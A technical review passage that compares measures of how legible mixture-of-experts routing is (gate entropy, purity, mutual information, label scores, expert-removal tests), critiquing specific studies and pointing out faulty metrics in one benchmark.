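After training, many tasks rarely or never used most of the experts, although overall use was balanced. Chen and colleagues could delete the experts that a task never used without reducing accuracy on that task. A table of tasks and experts would therefore show which group of experts serves each task, but not which experts in that group process a given part of an image, because the loss does not reward any pattern in that choice.

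Each task has its own router, and the model adds a vector identifying the task to the experts' input, so it also doesn't have to infer the task. A language model gets no label identifying a token as coming from law or medicine.

The result depends on the labels the developer supplies. If the labels were the four domains, the loss would favour Router T over Router S, even though a person could learn Router S from eight short phrases. If the labels were the months when documents were collected, the loss would encourage experts to specialise by month. *An Efficient General-Purpose Modular Vision Model via Multi-Task Heterogeneous Training* (2023) reuses the loss with datasets in place of tasks and a separate router for each dataset. The goal is to let a new dataset use a small subset of the experts, so datasets are sensible labels. But a dataset can mix many subjects, so an expert assigned to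 one dataset may still be hard to describe.

A router can also raise some versions of mutual information without changing any decision. If the calculation uses all the router's probabilities, the mutual information between Router T and the domains is only 0.08 bits. Multiplying all its scores by 6.6 would raise the chosen expert's probability from 0.4 to 0.97 and the mutual information to 1.76 bits, but every token would still go to the same expert.

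Load balancing can raise or lower the mutual information between routing and clusters in the data, even when training does not target that measure. In an experiment on artificial data with 16 hidden clusters, Mankash and colleagues varied only the training pressure on the router. Without balancing, the routing carried 0.009 nats of information about the cluster, out of a possible 2.77. Light balancing raised this to 1.56, and the strongest balancing lowered it to 0.31. Light balancing probably prevented collapse, while strong balancing spread each cluster over most of the experts. The model reconstructed 97.3% of examples exactly without balancing and 97.4% with light balancing, so routing that matched the clusters made little difference to reconstruction.

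### Training for stability or a good label

A loss could penalise a router for choosing different experts for a sentence and its paraphrase. Router C would avoid the penalty entirely by sending every input to one expert. Load balancing would prevent that, but a router could still assign meanings to experts arbitrarily.

Detection scores are harder to use as a target because someone has to write and test new labels as the router changes. A router trained this way could divide words by their first letter, so that labels such as "words beginning with A to F" would predict every choice. The router would be legible, but its choices would reveal almost nothing about how the model processes text. If the reader were a language model, training could also favor choices that score well only because of the reader's mistakes. A useful target would have to include the quality of the routed model's predictions,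 and people would need to check the labels.

### A quarter of a million experts

Another approach is to provide so many experts that each can handle a single concept. Monet has 262,144 experts per layer. It builds them by pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. An expert's routing score is the product of the scores for its two halves.

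Park and colleagues first listed the tokens that gave an expert its highest routing scores. One expert responded to names of US states. Two others responded to "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". These examples suggest that the routing depends on context. Because they include only the highest-scoring tokens, they show that an expert's top tokens have something in common, but not whether its other tokens fit the same pattern.

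The researchers then removed experts by domain. They assigned an expert to one of 14 exam domains if its routing probability there was at least twice that in any other domain. By their counts, about 32% of experts were assigned to a domain. In a version trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points and on problems in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. There were three times as many JavaScript experts, but removing them lowered the success rate on JavaScript problems by only 9.1 points.

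The comparisons with other models are less convincing. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold rule, so the researchers removed the most activated expert for each domain instead, which changed the method as well as the model. Removing the same number of random experts from Monet would be a better control for the effect of losing experts.

These tests concern the routing, but they don't test whether a person could predict it. Park and colleagues had the model describe some of its own experts and acknowledge that they evaluated the descriptions only qualitatively. For an expert whose strongest tokens all came from the word "cartilage", two of the four descriptions referred to a thin protective membrane, which would not help a reader identify cartilage. Even perfect labels would be cumbersome, because at five words each, the labels for one layer would total 1.3 million words.

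### Experts that write to separate places

Mankash and colleagues changed where experts write their output. In a standard layer, all the selected experts write to the same coordinates. In the paper's main design, each of 768 experts reads the token's whole vector but writes a single number to its own fixed output coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token, and the other coordinates receive nothing.

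They measured how specifically a short description fits a coordinate. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where its value was especially high, then rated how well the description fitted another 20. To correct for vague descriptions, the researchers repeated the rating with a description borrowed from another coordinate:

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

Here r is the rating with the correct description and q is the rating with the borrowed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As a second control, they rotated the output at random, so each new coordinate mixed all the old ones.

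| Model | Correct description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Wide experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The controls reverse the ranking of the two models with experts. Standard experts have the highest raw score, but their descriptions fit other coordinates almost as well. The drop after rotation shows that the wide experts' advantage depends on the particular coordinates the model uses.

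However, this measures outputs, not routing choices. In the new design, a coordinate's strongest passages all come from tokens the router sent to one expert, but they are a tiny fraction of those tokens. If the 1,024 test sequences were as long as those used in training, an average expert would receive about 52,000 tokens, and the test used at most 40 of them. In the standard model, a coordinate doesn't belong to any expert, so its low specificity doesn't show whether a person could predict the routing.

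Another of their experiments shows that one of the two properties can improve while the other barely changes. On artificial data with 32 hidden causes, the routing carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause with standard experts and 3.01 with wide ones, out of a possible 3.47. The routers matched the causes about equally well, but the wide experts' outputs separated the causes more clearly.

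The clearer outputs came with worse predictions. The language model with wide experts had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.220 for the one with standard experts, so its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) was about 22% higher. The standard model also had a third more parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

### Inspecting a rule and predicting a choice

Some designs aim to make the routing rule itself easier to inspect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, store a vector called a centroid for each expert. The router converts a token's vector into a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose centroids point in the most similar directions:

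sᵢ = 30 × cos(position of the token, centroid of expert i)

Anyone with access to the model can see how close a token's vector is to each expert's centroid, which helps to trace a routing decision. But predicting the decision from text would require knowing the token's vector, which depends on all the earlier layers. A person would also need a description in words of what lies near each centroid. Routing by distance to a centroid isn't very different from ordinary routing, which also compares the token's vector with a stored vector for each expert.

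DeepSeek-V4's hash layers follow a rule that can be inspected completely, but they have no usable description. Router T would be legible even if its scores came from a large network that nobody could analyse.

### The cost of choosing a different rule

If many routing rules work about equally well, developers could choose a legible one with little loss in performance. Ternovtsii and Bilak offer some support for this in 62 experiments on small language models, the largest with 76 to 84 million parameters. They compared five versions of cosine routing, including one that selected 12 experts at once and another that selected four experts three times in succession. Over three runs of each version, perplexity ranged only from 33.93 to 34.72.

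Arbitrary routing rules did only moderately worse than the best cosine run. Perplexity was 35.03 (about 3% higher) with random centroids that never changed during training, and 36.04 (about 6% higher) with a fixed assignment based on position. A standard linear router did somewhat better than all of these, though it had more parameters. The experts evidently adapted to whichever tokens they received.

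Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point reached similar perplexity but learned different experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the 20 vocabulary items that each expert promoted most, and found that an expert shared about five of them with its closest match in the other run. They call this about 500 times the chance level, but they calculated chance for a single random pair, whereas the result is the best match among 1,024 experts. The best of 1,024 random lists would usually share one item, so the overlap is only five or six times what chance would give. A developer who retrained a model would probably have to describe most of its experts again.

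The small differences in perplexity may also reflect how little the experts contributed. A network with no experts and the same amount of computation per token had a perplexity of 34.49. The best cosine run improved on this by only 1.6%, and both arbitrary rules did worse than the network with no experts. Routing could matter much more in models that rely more on their experts.

None of these rules was designed to be legible, either. The five cosine versions differ mainly in how they apply the same rule, and the arbitrary rules need not group related text. A rule based on topics would also have to place words that belong to no topic, and the reference router in the MoE Routing Testbed beat learned routing only when it left about half the tokens free. The experiments make it plausible that a partly legible rule would reduce performance only slightly, but they don't show this for a rule that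 covers every token.

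## Whether the measures agree with one another

The ranking of the four example routers depends on the measure. The table uses the usual direction for each measure. Low gate entropy, for example, counts as good because researchers often interpret it as confidence.

| Measure | T | S | H | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy (bits) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 | H = C > T = S |
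| Local usage | 93% | 93% | 6% | 6% | H = C > T = S |
| Load entropy (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | T = S = H > C |
| Global usage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | T = S = H > C |
| Gini coefficient of loads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | T = S = H > C |
| Information about the input, top expert always chosen (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | T = S = H > C |
| Information about the input, expert drawn at random (bits) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 0 | H > T = S > C |
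| Monet's uniformity and ambiguity losses, summed | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.42 | 3.49 | H > T = S > C |
| Mutual information with domain (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | T > S > H = C |
| Purity with domains | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | T > S > H = C |
| Highest preference ratio | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | T > S > H = C |
| Divergence from layer's average (bits) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | T > S > H = C |
| Mutual information with micro-domain (bits) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | T = S > H = C |
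| Wording test, corrected for chance | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | T = S > H |
| Meaning test, corrected for chance | −0.33 | −0.11 | 1 | undefined | T > S > H |
| F1 of the best short label for expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | T = S = C > H |
| The same, minus the F1 for always answering yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | T = S > H = C |

Counting ties, each router ranks first on at least one measure and last on at least one other. Gate entropy and purity rank the four routers in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Because the routers are invented, they show only that such conflicts are possible, not how often they occur in trained models.

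### Three kinds of agreement

Two measures can agree across the experts of one model, across its layers, or across several models, and one kind of agreement does not imply another. Suppose every expert in one model has a purity near 0.5 and a label score near 0.6, and every expert in another has a purity near 0.3 and a label score near 0.4. Both measures rank the first model higher, but if the small differences within each model are random, purity does not help find the experts with the best labels in either one.

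Some pairs of measures can be compared only in certain ways because they apply to different units. Purity and label scores are computed for each expert, load entropy for each layer, and gate entropy for each token, though gate entropy can be averaged over a layer. A comparison across experts can have thousands of data points, but one across layers rarely has more than a few dozen, and one across models rarely more than a handful.

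### Across experts

The largest comparison across experts comes from *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, in which Ternovtsii and Bilak trained pairs of small language models that differed only in the router. One model in each pair used a standard linear router. The other stored an anchor vector for each expert and scored the expert by the cosine between its anchor and the token's vector, multiplied by a learned constant that settled near 9.7.

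Each model had four layers of 256 experts and was trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. In the main pair, the router selected one expert per token for the first two passes through the text and four from the third pass on. In another pair, it started with two experts per token. The researchers trained each of the four versions from three random starting points, for 12 runs in total. A balancing loss penalised any expert whose average probability fell below 0.05% or rose above 0.40%. An equal share would be 0.39%.

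They then scored the experts in three ways:

- Embedding cohesion is the average cosine similarity between an expert's top 20 tokens, using vectors from a separate model built to compare sentences.
- Vocabulary entropy is the normalised entropy of the mix of tokens that an expert receives, so a low value means a narrow vocabulary.
- For coherence ratings, three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6) saw ten tokens per expert and rated from 1 to 10 how well they belonged together. These were the tokens with the highest preference ratios for that expert.

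The ratings cover the main pair of models from one starting point. Seven of their combined 2,048 experts received no tokens, leaving 2,041. The judges didn't know which router an expert came from or how it had scored on the other measures.

Embedding cohesion had almost no relation to the ratings. Its rank correlation with them was between −0.05 and −0.14, depending on the judge, so it explained less than 2% of the variance, and the sign was the opposite of the one expected. Vocabulary entropy correlated more strongly with the ratings, at between −0.13 and −0.35. A negative correlation is expected here because a narrow vocabulary should look more coherent. Vocabulary entropy still explained at most 12% of the variance.

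Careless judging can't explain this, because the judges' ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.93 when they rated the same lists again. Ratings based on different tokens from the same experts might be less stable, since van der Ben and colleagues found that drawing new examples changed the scores of feature labels far more than rewording the labels did.

A likelier explanation is that the judges and the embedding model group things by different criteria. The judges classed 44–54% of the experts as syntactic (handling things like punctuation, suffixes and function words), 18–37% as topical, and the rest as mixed. A person or a language model can easily recognize "-ing" and "-ed" as verb endings, but a model built to compare the meanings of sentences may not place them close together. If this explanation is right, cohesion should correlate more strongly with the ratings among topical experts than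 among syntactic ones, which would be easy to check.

Some of vocabulary entropy's advantage may come from load, the number of tokens an expert receives. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an expert that receives only 100 tokens cannot have a normalised entropy above log 100 / log 32,000, or about 0.44, even if those tokens are unrelated. The correlations also pool experts from four layers of two models, so they may partly reflect differences between layers. The ratings measure coherence but not coverage.

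### Two routers with the same training

The matched pair also allows a comparison between models. The table shows the main pair, with averages over layers.

| Measure | Cosine router | Linear router |
|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy, normalised | 0.865 | 0.705 |
| Vocabulary entropy, normalised | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Embedding cohesion | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| Mutual information between token and expert, normalised | 0.515 | 0.512 |
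| Divergence between experts' vocabularies | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Average rating (Gemini) | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| Average rating (GPT) | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Average rating (Claude) | 5.95 | 5.76 |
| Perplexity | 12.57 | 12.45 |

Only gate entropy separates the two routers clearly. Its averages correspond to about 121 effective experts per token for the cosine router and 50 for the linear one. In the linear router's third layer, normalised entropy fell to 0.47, or about 14 effective experts, whereas no layer of the cosine router went below 0.82. The routers' mutual information differs by 0.003, less than the variation between starting points, and none of the judges' preferences for the cosine router is statistically significant.

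The contrast comes from the design of the routers. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which limits how far apart the cosine router's scores can be, while a linear router's scores have no such limit. Larger gaps between scores lower the gate entropy but need not change which experts are chosen, and mutual information with the token depends only on that choice. Someone who took low gate entropy as a sign of legibility would prefer the linear router, although the two sort tokens about equally well.

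The mutual information figures are not very precise either. With 32,000 tokens and 256 experts, there are 8.2 million possible token-expert pairs, several times the number of selections in the validation text. Sampling bias has probably raised both figures and could hide a small difference between them.

Vocabulary entropy is harder to reconcile with mutual information, because the two are parts of one equation:

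I(token; expert) = H(token) − Σ fₑ H(token | e), summed over experts e

Here fₑ is the load of expert e, and H(token | e) is its vocabulary entropy before normalisation. Both models processed the same text, so H(token) is the same for both. If the cosine router's experts have narrower vocabularies on average, its mutual information must be higher by the same amount. Assuming the researchers normalised by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, the gap in vocabulary entropy is about 0.37 nats, but the gap in mutual information is at most 0.03.

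The most likely explanation is that the published average counts all experts equally, whereas the equation weights them by load. The cosine router's narrower vocabularies would then belong mostly to experts it seldom uses. The two figures may also come from different sets of runs, since the paper gives a spread over three starting points for mutual information but not for vocabulary entropy.

### Pieces of one word

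The same study includes a small test of stability. Ternovtsii and Bilak chose 100 words that the tokeniser splits into two to five pieces, placed each in ten sentences, and measured the fraction of a word's pieces that had the same top expert. The average was 0.453 for the cosine router and 0.443 for the linear one. The linear router scored slightly higher in the first layer. The cosine router scored higher in the last layer, 0.469 to 0.443, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

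The researchers give the chance level as 1 in 256, which is about right if they compared the pieces in pairs. Their wording is closer to dividing the size of the largest group of pieces sharing an expert by the number of pieces. In that case, a two-piece word could never score below 0.5, or a five-piece word below 0.2, so an average of 0.45 could be only a little above the minimum. Either way, the two routers differ by about one percentage point, so this test, like mutual information and the ratings, indicates that they are nearly equal.

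### Across layers

Lasy and colleagues scored five layers of gpt-oss-20b in two ways that one might expect to agree. Their probes use sparse autoencoder features directly to predict whether an expert is selected, while their label scores depend on a written description of such features. They used two autoencoders, which keep 128 and 64 features active per token. All figures in the table are F1 scores.

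| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 128 features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |
| Label, 128 features | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.448 |
| Probe, 64 features | 0.552 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.297 | 0.773 |
| Label, 64 features | 0.490 | 0.542 | 0.465 | 0.509 | 0.470 |
| Probe, 128 neurons | 0.519 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.630 |
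| Table of single words | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |

Layer 20 has the best probe and, with the 128-feature autoencoder, the worst labels. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two rows, but the rank correlation calculated from these figures is −0.9 with 128 features and −0.2 with 64. With only five layers, a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction occurs by chance about one time in 12. The figures therefore show no agreement between the two measures, but they cannot establish that labels get worse as probes get better.

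Lasy and colleagues attribute the weak probe at layer 16 to the autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activity worst at that layer. The neuron probe's score of 0.559 there supports this, since it is not unusually low. They add that label scores may hide the problem because a label passes through a writer and a reader before it is scored. But the autoencoder's failure at layer 16 cannot fully explain why the probes and labels disagree. Without that layer, the 128-feature probes and labels rank the remaining four in exactly opposite orders, and replacing the feature probe with the neuron probe over all five layers still gives a correlation of −0.7.

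The label scores may be too close together to rank. They span only 0.08, and with 15 positive passages per expert, sampling error in a layer's average is probably around 0.02. The layer rankings from the two sets of labels correlate at only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the two sets of feature probes. Because the label rankings are this inconsistent, they can't be expected to match those from any other measure closely.

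Labels may also do best where routing depends on the word itself, since that kind of dependence is easy to describe. Both sets of label scores have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the table of single words. With only five points, this is weak evidence, but the pattern would explain why layer 4 has good labels despite a mediocre probe. A probe can add up small contributions from more than a hundred features, which no reader could do from a description.

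Herbst and colleagues found that in OLMoE, specialisation in received tokens rose early and then more strongly in the middle layers, while specialisation in promoted tokens rose late. Their label scores followed neither pattern and stayed high throughout, although scores that start near the maximum have little room to rise.

### Across models

*DBES* applies several measures to five large models. Concentration is the divergence between a dataset's use of the experts and equal use. Persistence is the share of ten-token stretches in which at least one expert stays selected throughout. The table shows the published figures for concentration and domain isolation, averaged over nine datasets.

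| Model | Concentration | Domain isolation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.69% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.73% |

Concentration and isolation both place the three Qwen models above GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers treat this as a positive correlation between specialisation and the separation of domains. Part of this correlation follows mathematically from how the measures are defined. If every dataset used all the experts equally, the datasets' profiles would be identical and isolation would be zero, so low concentration forces low isolation. High concentration, however, can occur with either high or low isolation. Router C, for example, has the highest possible concentration in every domain and an isolation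 of zero.

DeepSeek-R1 ranks last on both of those measures and first on persistence, though the paper's text describes its persistence as low. Across the five models, persistence has a rank correlation of about zero with concentration and −0.6 with isolation. Three of the five models are closely related, so these correlations rest on even less evidence than five independent models would provide.

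Two methods from the same family of measures can also rank models in opposite orders. RouterInterp's labels score higher on OLMoE than on gpt-oss-20b, but the labels of Herbst and colleagues score higher on gpt-oss-20b.

### Causal importance as an outside check

All these measures come from observing a model as it runs. An independent check is to remove an expert and record how the model's predictions change. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) used this check to test four statistics that engineers rely on when choosing which experts to delete: an expert's load, its average gate weight when selected, the average size of its activity, and how much that activity varies.

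They tested each statistic in five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations with 200 token positions each. Among the experts the router had selected at each position, they removed the one with the highest value of the statistic and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same for the one with the lowest. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the top expert should usually raise the loss more.

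They expressed the difference in damage as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. Values of d ranged from −0.13 to 0.22, and no combination passed both of their significance tests after correcting for the number of comparisons. They concluded that none of the statistics predicts which experts matter for a given token.

That conclusion is a sound warning to engineers but slightly too strong. Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. For the size of an expert's activity, 14 of 15 effects are positive, and the average is 0.065. If the 15 samples are independent, that average is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. This effect is probably real but nearly useless, because the expert with the larger typical activity would matter more at only about 53% of positions.

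As a control, the researchers ranked experts by their gate weight for the token. This gave a d of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, which they present as proof that the test can detect an effect. But they judged the control by a looser rule. They had dismissed a d of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE because its p-value on a second significance test was 0.036, above the corrected threshold. The control's p-value on the second test was 0.019, also above its corrected threshold of 0.01.

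The rank correlations are also weak. The correlation between the ratio of highest to lowest gate weight and the difference in damage ranged from −0.06 to 0.20 in OLMoE, and from −0.09 to 0.09 in the other two models. A further analysis of Qwen1.5-MoE suggests that the link between gate weight and damage weakens after the expert's layer. Across the 60 experts in a layer, average gate weight correlated at 0.56 to 0.74 with how far removing the expert shifted the layer's output, but the size of that shift correlated at only 0.08 to 0.39 with its effect on the scores the model gives to possible next words.

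Removing experts also does little damage in most layers, so there is little to predict. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and removing seven of them in any of the five earlier layers tested raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431 nats, mostly because of a minority of tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, but the loss on the worst-affected 5% of tokens rose by more than 2.6 nats.

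An expert's importance is separate from its legibility. The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL were easy to describe but dispensable, and Router H's experts could all be indispensable without their inputs being any easier to describe. The audit's findings therefore don't count against a measure meant to predict routing, though importance can show whether a particular routing decision is worth predicting. The audit also covers only load, gate weight and activity, and doesn't test whether an expert with a high purity or a good label matters more than others.

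Removing experts can expose a bad label. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled experts by the words their outputs promote, then blocked four of them, one at a time, on prompts related to the label. Blocking the expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, and blocking the one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking the expert for number words had no effect, and blocking the one for connectives such as "moreover" lowered the probability of connectives by only 0.4%.

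Blocking two of the four experts had little effect because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts. Knowing which words these two experts promote therefore did not help predict when the router would use them. This failure of legibility could easily be mistaken for a lack of importance. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but that is a weak comparison because an expert picked at random from 1,024 would rarely be in use.

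### Expected disagreements and faulty measures

Measures of different things need not agree. Gate entropy and mutual information disagree for the matched routers, as do received and promoted tokens in OLMoE. Purity measured with broad domains can likewise be low even when labels are accurate, and it should be low if the superposed account of specialisation is right.

Regular routing can also be hard to describe. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues compared 200 texts in five models and found that texts with more similar internal vectors used more similar experts. This pattern only helps someone who can already say what makes two internal vectors similar. They also found that router confidence fell when they shuffled or reversed the words of a text. Gate entropy therefore depends partly on how unusual the text is, which is another reason it can differ from measures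 of what experts handle.

Disagreement is more worrying when two measures are supposed to capture the same property. Embedding cohesion and the judges' ratings are both meant to show whether an expert's tokens belong together, but they barely correlate. Cohesion is the more doubtful measure, because the ratings are repeatable and correlate modestly with vocabulary entropy. Its definition is also unclear. The paper defines both cohesion and another measure, external purity, as the average similarity of an expert's top 20 tokens according to the same outside model. Yet the cosine router scores 0.232 on one and 0.362 on the other, so at least one definition must be incomplete.

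Some measures can be found faulty without comparing them with others. The "routing stiffness score" in *DBES* multiplies each of the router's probabilities by a random +1 or −1 and averages the results. Its expected value is zero for any fixed router, because each sign is equally likely. The reported score for one model was 0.0000399 with 500 random draws, 0.0000200 with 1,000 and 0.0000100 with 2,000. *DBES* calls this convergence, but an estimate of a property of the router would settle at one value instead of halving each time the number of draws doubled. Random error would shrink by a factor of only about 1.4 with each doubling, so the score looks like a constant divided by the number of draws.

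The effective rank in the same benchmark has a different problem. It treats the use of experts as a table with one row per layer and one column per expert number, then measures how varied the rows are from the table's singular values σ:

R = (Σσ)² / (m Σσ²)

Here m is the smaller of the number of layers and the number of experts. The score depends on how the experts are numbered, which a sound measure shouldn't do because the numbering is arbitrary. For example, if a model has two layers with two experts each, and both layers send everything to expert 1, the score is 0.5. Swapping the numbers of the two experts in the second layer raises the score to 1, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

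Average co-activation, the frequency with which two experts process the same token, is the same for every router that selects four of 256 experts per token. Four selected experts form six pairs, and 256 experts form 32,640, so the average over all pairs is always 6/32,640, or about 0.00018. Ternovtsii and Bilak report a value of about 0.0002 for their cosine and linear routers and take it as a sign that the router selects experts independently, but any such router would give this value. Only the spread around the average could show whether some experts tend to be selected together.

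Falke and colleagues complain that several recent measures of specialisation are hard to interpret, and their testbed suggests a remedy. Before applying a measure to an unknown router, researchers could try it on a router that follows labelled domains and on one that hashes the vocabulary. A measure that can't separate the two, or scores the hashing router higher, is unsuitable as evidence of legibility.

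### Comparisons still missing

Several of the most informative comparisons have apparently never been made on a single model. In some cases, the necessary data already exist.

| Pair of measures | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|
| Gate entropy and detection score | Each measured by layer, but on different models |
| Purity or preference ratio and detection score | Lasy and colleagues have preference ratios and label scores for gpt-oss-20b, but do not compare them expert by expert |
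| Number of feature clusters and detection score | Both exist for the same layers of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, again without a comparison by expert |
| Routing agreement between paraphrases and detection score | Tests with word senses and translations, without label scores for the same experts |
| Coherence ratings and detection score | Ratings for the cosine and linear routers, with no test of labels on new text |
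| Themes in what experts contribute and labels for what they receive | Separate studies of Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Causal importance and detection score | Engmann and colleagues removed experts from layers of OLMoE that Lasy and colleagues labelled |
| People's accuracy in predicting routing and any other measure | People's agreement with a model reader on 150 passages |

OLMoE would be the easiest model to start with. Its layers 11 and 15 already have autoencoders, expert labels and removal experiments, and it would take little computation to add gate entropy, purity and routing agreement for the 128 experts in those layers. That is enough experts to detect a correlation of about 0.25 between any two of the measures.
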